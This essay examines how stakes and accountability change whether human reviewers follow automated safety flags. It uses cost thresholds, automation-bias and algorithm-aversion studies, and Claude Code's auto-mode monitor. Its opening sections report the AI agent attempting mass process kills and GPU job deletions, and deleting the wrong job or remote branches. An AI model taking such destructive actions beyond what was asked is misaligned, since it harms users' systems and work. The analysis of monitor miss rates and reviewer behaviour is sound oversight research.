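# How stakes and accountability change whether human reviewers follow automated safety flags

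## Flags, overrides and the cost of each mistake

Many organisations use automated systems to check more cases than their staff could read. Prescribing software compares drug orders with patients' records, banks score card payments for fraud, and AI companies run classifiers over the commands their AI agents propose. These systems are monitors, and the marks they put on possibly harmful cases or actions are flags. Often a person then reviews the flagged case and either stops it or lets it go ahead. Psychologists, physicians, accountants and engineers have studied this decision, and they disagree about how it changes when the possible losses grow or when the reviewer will have to answer for the choice.

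### One flagged command

Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, lets an AI model called Claude write software and run commands on a user's machines. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session inside the company in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of programs that run together on a computing cluster). Claude had also queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, the processors used to train AI models. A monitor flagged the commands before they ran.

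After a block like this one, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If it asks, an engineer must decide whether to stop the flagged command or let it run. The text of the command isn't enough to decide, because the same deletion can be disastrous or routine depending on what the engineer wanted and whose jobs those are. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes milder cases from the company's incident log. One user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Another asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent started deleting those on the remote server. Anthropic also examined harmful actions that its monitor had let through, and found that in most of them the monitor had correctly identified the dangerous operation but misjudged whether the user had agreed to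 it. The monitor can only infer that agreement, which the engineer may well know about.

A monitor errs when it flags a harmless action (a false alarm) or passes a harmful one (a miss). A reviewer can override the monitor by dismissing a flag or by stopping an action that the monitor passed. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer drew the matching distinction between compliance, which is acting on a warning, and reliance, which is taking no precautions unless a warning comes.

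Reviewers of AI agents get far more chances to dismiss a flag than to stop an unflagged action. When the monitor is on, Claude Code doesn't ask anyone before running a command that passes, so an engineer can stop such a command only if they happen to be watching. Escalation, which means passing a case to a reviewer or from one reviewer to a more senior one, normally starts with a flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, one or two in every thousand, and that people review about 50 of those, so the cases that reach a reviewer there already carry a flag.

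### What each mistake costs

Stakes are the losses that depend on the decision. S is the extra loss from stopping a harmless action instead of letting it run, and H is the extra loss from letting a harmful action run instead of stopping it.

Anthropic has scored H on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. S is easier to overlook, and it depends partly on how engineers build the system around the monitor. In Claude Code, a false alarm typically leads to one retry, since Claude looks for another route. If every block ended the session, the same false alarm could lose hours of work.

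The two costs fix a benchmark for the reviewer. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, given the flag and whatever else the reviewer knows. Stopping is a mistake only if the action was harmless, so it costs (1 − p) × S on average. Letting the action run costs p × H on average. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × S < p × H,

which rearranges to

p > S / (S + H).

Ling and Sheng (2008) derive the rule this way for software classifiers in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, building on Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Medicine has a similar rule, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) trace to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer in *The threshold model revisited*. Under that rule, a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what a sick patient gains from treatment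 and the harm is what a healthy patient loses by it. If H is the benefit and S is the harm, this threshold is also S/(S + H).

High stakes can lower or raise this threshold. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives an example of each. A doctor may treat for malaria even when the diagnosis is improbable, because untreated malaria can kill quickly. The same doctor may want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, because the treatment is so toxic.

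In Elkan's example of card payments, it can be rational for a bank to refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan supposes that refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, while approving a payment earns the bank 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. The threshold stays near 2% for larger payments because the fixed $20 amounts matter little by then, and the possible fee and fraud loss both grow in proportion to the payment.

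The rule is meant to guide reviewers' decisions, but it predicts them poorly. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that the calculated thresholds have typically looked implausibly different from the ones doctors apply. The rule also assumes that no further information is available, but the engineer with the flagged command can usually open the log or ask a colleague whose jobs are running.

### Ten thousand actions

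Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. The base rate, meaning the share of harmful actions before anyone has seen a flag, is 0.2%. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | about 200 | about 218 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 9,780 | about 9,782 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

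Of about 218 flags, 18 fall on harmful actions, so the predictive value of a flag is 8.3%. The monitor catches nine in ten harmful actions but still raises about eleven false alarms for each correct flag, because there are 499 harmless actions for every harmful one and it flags 2% of the harmless ones.

Predictive value depends on how common harmful actions are as much as on the monitor. The same monitor's flags would be right 0.9% of the time if 2 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, and 48% of the time if 200 were.

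The false-alarm rate matters just as much when harm is rare, as figures from Anthropic's monitor illustrate. A fast first filter, instructed to err towards blocking, flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. A slower classifier then re-examines the flagged actions. Together they flag 0.4% of harmless actions and miss 17% of harmful ones. If 0.2% of actions were harmful, a flag from the filter alone would be right about 2% of the time, and a flag from the full system about 29% of the time. The exact values are uncertain because the 0.2% base rate is an assumption and the miss rates are based on only 52 real actions.

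Whether a reviewer should follow a flag that is right 8.3% of the time depends on S and H.

| S | H | Threshold | Cost of stopping all 218 | Cost of letting all 218 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2.0% | 200 | 900 |
| 10 | 50 | 16.7% | 2,000 | 900 |
| 10 | 500 | 2.0% | 2,000 | 9,000 |

With S = 1 and H = 50, the reviewer should stop every flagged action, even though eleven out of twelve stops will be mistakes. With S = 10 and H = 50, the reviewer should dismiss the flags unless checking turns up more evidence of harm. A finding that is a little over twice as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones would be enough, because it would raise the chance of harm above 16.7%.

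Multiplying both costs by ten, from 1 and 50 to 10 and 500, changes no decision. Elkan notes that changing the unit in which costs are measured cannot change which choice is best. There is therefore no single correct way for "higher stakes" to affect how often people follow flags. Reviewers should follow more flags if only H rises and dismiss more if only S rises. An experimenter who raises "the stakes" without establishing which cost has risen cannot tell whether participants responded well.

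On these numbers, only 2 in about 9,782 unflagged actions are harmful, so a reviewer with no other evidence should stop one only if H is more than about 4,900 times S.

### Telling cases apart, and leaning

A reviewer can catch more harm just by stopping more actions, without getting any better at recognising which ones are harmful. Someone who stops half of the 218 flagged actions at random will catch about 9 harmful ones and block about 100 harmless ones, while someone who stops them all will catch 18 and block 200.

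Suppose instead that a reviewer reads the session log each time and stops 15 of the harmful actions and 40 of the harmless ones, so they can at least partly tell the two apart. At S = 10 and H = 50, the remaining mistakes cost 550, compared with 900 for dismissing every flag. If both costs are ten times larger, the threshold stays the same, but reading the logs saves 3,500 instead of 350. Larger stakes can therefore justify more careful checking even when they don't justify leaning further towards stopping actions or letting them run.

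Statisticians measure how well people distinguish two things separately from how much they lean towards one answer, and a catch rate alone measures neither. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused Claude Code's commands one at a time, without seeing a monitor's flags. Partway through, the research vendor swapped in a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They may have stopped reading, or they may have kept reading but become more inclined to approve after so many harmless commands. Anthropic's article doesn't say how often the same people refused harmless commands, which we would need to know to distinguish these explanations.

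*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) raises the same concern about research on AI advice in general. A person who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well but is only complying. The review reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

### Following too readily, and refusing too readily

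Automation bias is following an automated cue, or the absence of one, without checking other available evidence. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports both forms. In the experiment, 120 medical students each completed nine simulated prescribing tasks. Each task had one serious error planted in the list of drugs, and the students could open a drug reference at any time. Without alerts, they missed the error in 49% of tasks. When the software was on but failed to flag the error, they missed it in 78%. In those same tasks, the software also raised a false alert about a safe drug, and the students left that drug out 64% of the time, compared with 7% without alerts. Because the faulty software always made both mistakes together, the false alert may have caused some of the extra misses by distracting the students. The patients were fictional,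 so the experiment shows how strong the bias can be when little is at stake.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human-oversight provision of the EU's AI Act, addresses this danger. It requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and to remain aware of automation bias. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Article 14 has no equivalent clause about wrongly rejecting a sound output.

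Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice despite knowing that the algorithm is better than the alternative. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) collect two dozen definitions in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some of which include any distrust of algorithms. They insist that the person must know the algorithm is better, because only then is refusing its advice clearly a mistake.

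Under that definition, a reviewer's decision to dismiss or follow a flag does not prove aversion or bias. At S = 10 and H = 50, a reviewer with no other information is right to dismiss all 218 flags, because following them all would cost the organisation an extra 1,100. For the same reason, the high override rates that hospitals report are hard to interpret without knowing how good the alerts were.

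### Answering for the decision

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone who can reward or punish. *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not* describes penalties ranging from scornful stares to the loss of a livelihood or worse. A reviewer may have to answer for how they made the decision (process accountability) or for its result (outcome accountability).

Either kind can make the reviewer's own losses differ from the organisation's. If S = 10 and H = 50 as before, but the reviewer expects blame worth a further 100 for wrongly dismissing a flag, the reviewer's private threshold drops from 16.7% to 6.3%. That is below the 8.3% predictive value of a flag, so the reviewer is better off stopping every flagged case, even though the organisation then loses 2,000 instead of the 900 it would lose if the reviewer dismissed every flag. This example doesn't show whether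 real reviewers reason this way, which has to be tested.

Researchers have offered four main views of how stakes and accountability affect the decision. The first is that people trust machines less when more is at stake, and Filiz and colleagues report that algorithm aversion becomes more frequent as the consequences grow more serious. The second is that people check more carefully, because expecting to have to justify a choice makes them think more systematically, as *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues. The third, less hopeful view is that people choose what they can defend. The psychologist Philip Tetlock said in a 2017 interview in Government Executive that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment and that some people cope by deferring to others. The fourth is that reviewers respond mainly to the quality of the flags and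 will dismiss poor ones regardless of the stakes or who holds them accountable.

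## The view that people trust machines less when more is at stake

Filiz and colleagues expected people to show less algorithm aversion when decisions were more serious. They reasoned that people put more thought into founding a company than into choosing a television programme, so when a mistake could kill someone or send them to prison, people should look harder at the odds and pick whichever option succeeds more often. In the experiment, people instead turned down the better algorithm most often where doing so could cause the most damage, a result the researchers called the "tragedy of algorithm aversion".

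In a survey by Grzymek and Puntschuh, cited by Filiz and colleagues, people were less willing to use an algorithm to diagnose disease or judge creditworthiness than to check spelling or plan a route. But they may have believed that route planners work better than diagnostic software, which would be a good reason to prefer a doctor. To rule that out, an experimenter has to keep the odds of success the same across tasks and tell participants what they are.

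### Six services with the same odds

In the 2023 experiment, 143 students at Ostfalia University in Germany each played a businessperson choosing whether a specialised algorithm or human experts would perform a service for customers. Each student saw one of six services. The algorithm always had a 70% chance of success and the experts 60%. Students received €2 for turning up and another €4 if the service succeeded. To determine whether it did, they drew from ten playing cards, of which seven won if they had chosen the algorithm and six if they had chosen the experts. Choosing the experts therefore cost a student 40 cents on average.

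Before choosing, the students rated how serious the situation was, from 0 to 10.

| Service | Average gravity rating | Chose the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.42 | 45.8% |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 48.0% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 54.5% |
| Selecting recipes for food boxes | 7.87 | 39.1% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 25.0% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 24.0% |

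Across the three grave services, 49.3% of students chose the experts over the algorithm, compared with 29.2% across the three trivial ones (p = 0.014). Each extra point of perceived gravity lowered the chance of choosing the algorithm by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3).

Fear of a bad outcome can't justify these choices, because the service either succeeds or fails, and the option with the better odds is the better one however bad failure would be. A student who dreaded a car crash had even more reason to choose the algorithm.

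The six services differ in much more than how serious their consequences are. A student might dislike self-driving cars, or think it wrong for software to assess a defendant, and so choose the experts whatever the stakes. Filiz and colleagues also concede that the stated odds may have clashed with what students already believed, since software has long helped to forecast the weather and self-driving cars are newer. They mention an earlier study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova that varied how badly an algorithm's mistake hurt someone, for instance by wrongly denying them a job or a loan, and found no effect on how strongly participants demanded that the algorithm be improved.

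### One company, two sets of consequences

Conference audiences and a journal reviewer raised the same objection about the six services. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) accepted it in *When it really matters* and ran a second experiment that changed only the consequences.

In another experiment, 150 students imagined that they helped manage a large company facing a complicated decision. They could follow an experienced management consultant, who gets 60 out of 100 such decisions right, or a specialised computer program, which gets 70 right. Half read that the outcome would barely change the company's turnover and profit. The other half read that failure would severely damage both and could put the company out of business.

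When little was at stake, 17.3% of participants (13 of 75) chose the consultant, compared with 30.7% (23 of 75) when the company's survival was at stake. The p-value is 0.056, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 27 percentage points. Among the 99 business students, the difference was larger, at 11.5% against 36.2% (p = 0.008). The researchers suggest that business students may be more familiar with this kind of decision.

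The effect appears only among the business students. Subtracting them from the totals leaves 51 students, of whom 7 of 23 (30%) chose the consultant when little was at stake and 6 of 28 (21%) did when a lot was. These groups are too small to establish a real reversal. Still, the researchers hadn't predicted a difference between faculties, so the p-value of 0.008 deserves less weight than it would if they had. The fairest figure is the one for all 150 students, which shows a gap in the same direction as the first experiment's, but smaller and from a cleaner comparison.

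### From choosing an adviser to judging a flag

Nobody in either experiment stood to lose more in the serious condition. In the second experiment, a successful decision earned the student €1 whether the company faced a trivial loss or ruin, so choosing the consultant cost an average of 10 cents in both cases. A student might willingly give up 10 cents to act as they think a responsible manager would. If so, the result is evidence about what people believe a serious decision calls for, and it may not apply to a reviewer whose own job or production system is at risk. Filiz and colleagues doubted that larger payments would have changed much in their first experiment, but left the question to later research.

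The students also chose an adviser before hearing any advice, whereas a reviewer already has the flag, can look at the case, and is deciding whether to stop one particular action. A reviewer who distrusts the monitor may still follow its flag, because the stakes also change how much evidence of harm the reviewer needs.

If the monitor's flags are right 8.3% of the time, a reviewer who trusts it less in serious cases might put the chance of harm there at only 4%. With S = 10 and H = 50, the threshold for stopping is 16.7%, so even a reviewer who fully trusts the monitor should dismiss the flag. If H rises to 500, the threshold drops to 2.0%, and the reviewer should stop the action despite trusting the monitor half as much. Someone who counted only overrides would see fewer of them in the serious cases and might conclude that trust had gone up.

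If reviewers trust the monitor less and give its flags less weight, they should also be less reassured when it passes an action, and should inspect more unflagged cases. The students' choice between two advisers doesn't show whether this happens.

A better way to isolate distrust of machines is to give people the same warning from a person and from a machine, and see which influences them more. Accounting researchers have done this with working auditors.

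### The same warning from a specialist and from software

Auditors often receive evidence that works much like a safety flag. A client reports an optimistic estimate, the audit firm's specialists produce evidence against it, and the auditor decides how large a correction to propose. An auditor who discounts that evidence lets the client's estimate stand.

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors responded differently when evidence against a client's estimate came from an AI system rather than from people. The working-paper version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports on 170 senior auditors from the Big 4 accounting firms, with an average of about four years' experience. They worked through the audit of a fictional bank's estimate of its loan losses. The estimate depended on the value of the property securing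 the loans, which the bank's management had set generously. The audit firm's evidence implied that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million.

Some auditors read that this evidence came from the firm's in-house valuation group, and others that it came from the firm's AI system, Amadeus. Both groups read the same description of its accuracy and reliability. The researchers also varied how the bank had reached its property values. In one version the bank applied detailed market data uniformly, and in the other it relied on loan officers and credit analysts, who used various methods.

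| How the bank valued the property | Average correction, evidence from people | Average correction, evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform method using market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Judgment of loan officers and analysts | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

Auditors gave the AI system's evidence much less weight when the bank's method looked orderly. When the bank had relied on its staff's judgment, it made no significant difference whether the contrary evidence came from the AI system or from human specialists. Auditors thought better of the bank's evidence when its method was orderly, whichever source had contradicted it, but this better opinion led them to propose smaller corrections only when the source was the AI system. They also worried more about the AI system's expertise than about the specialists', but the main result held after adjusting for this.

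This is closer to dismissing a flag than anything in the student experiments, and it involves professionals whom regulators have criticised for relying too little on their specialists. The result is fragile, though, because the analysis leaves out 29 auditors who misremembered who had supplied the evidence or how the bank had made its estimate. Including them raises the one-tailed p-value for the difference between the two rows from 0.02 to 0.16. Commerford and colleagues argue that these auditors hadn't paid enough attention and that their answers only added noise.

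A bigger limitation for the question of stakes is that every auditor faced the same possible $28 million error, so the experiment can't show whether they would have discounted the machine more if the error had been larger.

Familiarity may also matter. Only 4% of the auditors had worked with an AI system on an audit. *How Do Financial Executives Respond to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment with managers at audited companies. Managers whose own companies used AI recorded larger corrections when their auditor used AI than when the auditor did not, which is the opposite of aversion to AI.

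### Why a machine's warning might count for less

One explanation is that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a "perfect automation schema", in which users expect an algorithm to be flawless and take any error as proof that it is inadequate, but blame a person's error on circumstances. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, found that a good but imperfect record increased an algorithm's influence less than it increased a human adviser's, especially in decisions about financial reporting. Higher stakes could strengthen this reaction. Someone might tolerate an algorithm that fails three times in ten at forecasting the weather but be outraged by one that fails as often at driving, even after reading that human drivers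 fail four times in ten. Monitors for rare harms would fare badly under such a standard because they raise many false alarms.

People may also believe that a machine misses what is special about a case. A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Its supplement, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, includes an analysis that divides the studies into four groups by splitting them at the median on each measure. People preferred AI by an average of 0.20 standard deviations in the group where both conditions held, and preferred humans by between 0.36 and 0.70 in the other three. The supplement does not list stakes among the additional factors tested.

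Some of the gravity effect in the six-service experiment could come from a wish for personal treatment, since a patient's scan and a defendant's file are individual as well as serious. That explanation fits the business scenario less well, because its two versions describe the same kind of decision. Beliefs about an algorithm's flexibility seem to matter to auditors too. Gies Business' *Study* (2025), a summary from the University of Illinois business school, reports that auditors rely more on algorithms that learn than on static ones when a task is hard to predict.

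Sometimes the belief is correct, as when an engineer knows whose jobs an agent is about to delete and the monitor doesn't.

Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, offer a third explanation, that auditors protect their self-esteem by finding fault with advice that relies on AI. Audit firms now praise digital skills that many experienced auditors feel they lack, and such advice reminds them of this.

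In a test of the idea, highly experienced auditors ranked their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about the importance of their strongest skills, and others about the importance of their weakest. Next, all of them assessed a client's discount rate, the figure that converts future income into a present value. The client had chosen an aggressive rate, and a valuation specialist pointed this out. The specialist relied heavily on AI in some cases and little in others, but had the same qualifications and reached the same conclusion in all of them.

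Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI, and they judged the specialist less competent. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not give such advice less weight.

That comparison alone can't show whether thinking about one's strengths removes an existing aversion or thinking about one's weaknesses creates a new one. The second experiment therefore added a neutral group of auditors, who wrote about what they saw on their way to work (Moone, 2026, *Study*). Auditors who wrote about their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than this group did. Peecher and colleagues conclude that many auditors already feel inadequate about AI without being prompted, and that a short writing exercise can counteract the feeling.

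The comparison with the neutral group is good evidence that self-regard affects how auditors use such advice. In both experiments, however, the warning came from a human specialist who had used AI, so the auditors may have been judging a colleague's methods. Neither experiment tested whether the size of the client's possible misstatement mattered. It is still a guess that a serious case might increase the threat to reviewers' self-regard by making them feel that their competence is being judged.

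Some doctors may resist AI because they feel it threatens their skill. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were especially reluctant to follow them. But the experienced examiners were also more confident whether or not the AI was right, so they may just have trusted their own judgment.

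Another possibility is ordinary caution, which has the clearest connection to stakes. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports two experiments in which people took longer to respond to advice from an AI than to advice from a human. The researchers fitted models in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then responds. The threshold was higher for AI advice, both for agreeing and for disagreeing. They note that people also become more cautious when the possible gain or loss is larger. If the two effects add up, people should respond most slowly to serious flags from a machine. But slower responses don't necessarily mean more rejections. Participants agreed less often with the AI in only one of the two experiments, and only on difficult cases.

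### Raising the stakes with real money

Experiments that pay people for accuracy give their decisions real rather than imagined consequences, but the results conflict. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an early summary of work by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, cites two older studies, by Arkes and colleagues in 1986 and Ashton in 1990, in which financial incentives undermined the benefits of an algorithm. The incentives apparently encouraged people to put in unproductive effort of their own instead of following the algorithm.

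The newer experiment, *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024), found the reverse. Almost 1,500 people estimated prices with an algorithm's help. Those paid for their own performance or through a tournament worked longer and relied more on the algorithm than those on fixed pay. However, a bad estimate could reduce their own income but would not harm a third party, so people who respond to money in this way might still want a human to read a brain scan.

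Attitudes may also have shifted since the 1980s. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. The average aversion to AI was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies. Reactions were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management, which fits the stakes view, but those fields, like the six services, also differ in many other ways.

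*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides the best recent support for this view. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In some conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while declining cost nothing. With money at stake, they asked the AI for help on an average of 4.93 questions, compared with 5.44 without. In a follow-up that reminded participants of the stakes before every question, the average fell from 5.27 to 4.53, and the share of correct answers among people with access to the AI rose from 11% to 16%.

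A further experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, as a flag is shown to a reviewer. Stakes raised accuracy there too, from 7% to 14%. A few cents were therefore enough to make people rely less on the AI, although in the follow-up they still consulted it on three-quarters of the questions. It is harder to say whether they had come to trust machines less. The advice was nearly always wrong, so relying on it less was the right response, and without a human adviser for comparison we can't tell whether stakes would have reduced their reliance on a person's advice just as much.

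*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found a shift in the opposite direction. Fifty-two people diagnosed a made-up bone disease in images of virtual creatures, with help from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, its treatment carried little risk, and participants thought they could lose a £1.50 bonus. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, its treatment was invasive, and the bonus was £4.50 with a stricter accuracy target. This made both kinds of mistake more serious, since a missed case could kill and a false diagnosis would lead to invasive treatment.

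The high-stakes group took longer over each decision but made more errors when the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI contradicted it, but this advantage largely disappeared in the high-stakes group. Afterwards, the high-stakes group reported trusting the AI no less than the other group did. The experiment was small, and the two groups rated the task as equally important, so the high-stakes story may not have felt much more serious to the people who read it.

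## The view that stakes and accountability make people check more carefully

People who have an automated aid often stop looking at other evidence, even when it is in plain view. In *Automation*, a report on NASA-funded research, Skitka measured how much they miss. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they followed their position on a map and watched a set of gauges. Over the flights, 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, called for a button press. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map never did.

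The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid made recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. A student who followed a wrong recommendation may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the aid anyway. Skitka investigated this question with written scenarios that gave people both sources at once.

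Even so, students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it, because it helped so much on the events it got right. Someone who ignored the aid because of its failures would lose that help. They would do better to keep using it and check it against the gauges.

### Why pressure might lead to checking

People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to look for its weak points before anyone else does. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, summarises experiments by Tetlock in which accountable people reasoned in more complex ways and gave less weight to what they learned first. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, likens this reliance on early information to automation bias. The comparison applies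 to reviewers, who usually see the flag before anything else about the case. According to a review by Lerner and Tetlock that Wilkins cites, accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know the audience they will answer to.

Larger stakes could have the same effect for a simpler reason. Reading a session log takes as long for a scratch file as for a production database, but it can save much more for the database. In the earlier example, reading the logs saved about 1.6 per flag at the lower costs and about 16 per flag when both costs were ten times larger. If the time spent reading one log is valued at 5 on the same scale, checking is worthwhile only at the higher costs.

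This view can be tested. If stakes and accountability make reviewers check more carefully, reviewers should follow fewer wrong flags and reject fewer correct ones. If they only make reviewers more suspicious of the monitor, reviewers should still follow fewer wrong flags but reject more correct ones.

### Having to justify a flight

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known test of this view in 2000. As Cummings describes it, participants in a series of simulated flights had to justify both their strategies (process accountability) and their results (outcome accountability). They missed fewer events that the aid had failed to announce, followed fewer wrong recommendations and performed better overall. The better overall performance is the most informative result, because people who had merely stopped trusting the aid would have lost its help on the many events it got right. Cummings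 doesn't give the size of these gains.

*Check the box!* (2023), an article on automation bias in hiring, reports that people made fewer errors when researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) also reports that these two forms of accountability lower automation bias, while greater proficiency with AI does not reliably do so.

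A smaller experiment fits the same account. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable. We would expect this if accountable students were checking, because checking matters most when the aid is often wrong. But each of the four combinations of aid and accountability level had only about 13 students.

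Wilkins points out that a researcher was present in these experiments as an authority figure. A reviewer's manager is rarely in the room. Wilkins therefore had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner, with no such figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared with the partner and in the scores they and the partner achieved. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions or in how demanding they found the game.

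The comparison group makes this result hard to apply to a workplace. Players who think nobody is recording anything may stop trying, whereas reviewers usually know that the system logs their decisions. Wilkins also notes that most of these experiments were short and that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. For someone who reviews flags every day, the promise of an interview may have less effect after several months without one.

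### When professional pilots had to answer

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested accountability on professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer displays. The pilots flew scenarios with opportunities both to miss unannounced problems and to follow faulty automation. Imposing accountability on them had no significant effect on their performance.

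Some pilots nevertheless reported feeling accountable for their performance and their use of the automation. Those pilots checked the automation against other cues more often and made fewer errors. In an earlier study of two different groups of participants, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported less automation bias among people who perceived themselves as accountable.

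The second finding about the pilots is only a correlation, because the researchers could choose which pilots had to account for their performance but not which ones felt accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without the feeling causing the checking. Checking could also have caused the feeling, if pilots who had just compared several displays were more likely to describe themselves as accountable. The researchers also looked for this pattern after the experiment, which makes it more likely that the pattern arose by chance.

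The pilots' accounts of how they reached their decisions also call for caution, because the pilots tended to remember expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer who has to justify a decision afterwards may make the same honest mistake, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the reviewer checked.

Accountability helped students in a simulator but not pilots. One plausible explanation is that pilots already answer to an airline, a regulator and their passengers, so having to explain themselves to a researcher adds little. Skitka and colleagues had noticed a milder form of this problem in the laboratory, where participants tend to expect evaluation whatever the experimenter tells them. If this explanation is right, accountability should help most where reviewers currently answer to nobody, and more of it should do little for engineers who already expect to explain a deleted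 database.

### Paying for right answers

Money raises the stakes without requiring anyone to explain a decision. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, where the AI's advice was nearly always wrong, participants could decline to answer without penalty. Declining is the closest thing in these experiments to escalating a case, since a person who declines admits that they don't know enough to decide.

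The clearest figures come from the version that repeated the payment rule before every question.

| | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for AI advice, out of six questions | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| Correct answers, AI available | 11% | 16% |
| Correct answers, no AI | 28% | 27% |
| Declined to answer, AI available | 2% | 8% |
| Declined to answer, no AI | 32% | 41% |

A financial incentive helped only a little. Without it, access to the AI lowered participants' accuracy by 17 percentage points, and the incentive recovered about 5 of those points. People who could consult the AI were still much less willing to decline than people who could not, by 30 points without the incentive and 33 points with it.

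In an experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, a financial incentive increased how often people declined to answer by about as much with AI advice as without it. The share of declined answers rose by 6 points with AI and 9 points without, a difference well within what chance could produce. The researchers had predicted a smaller effect with AI, because a penalty for being wrong might not make people hesitate if they feel they have an answer. The predicted interaction was also absent from the two other experiments that varied both money and AI. Without the incentive, however, people with AI almost never declined.

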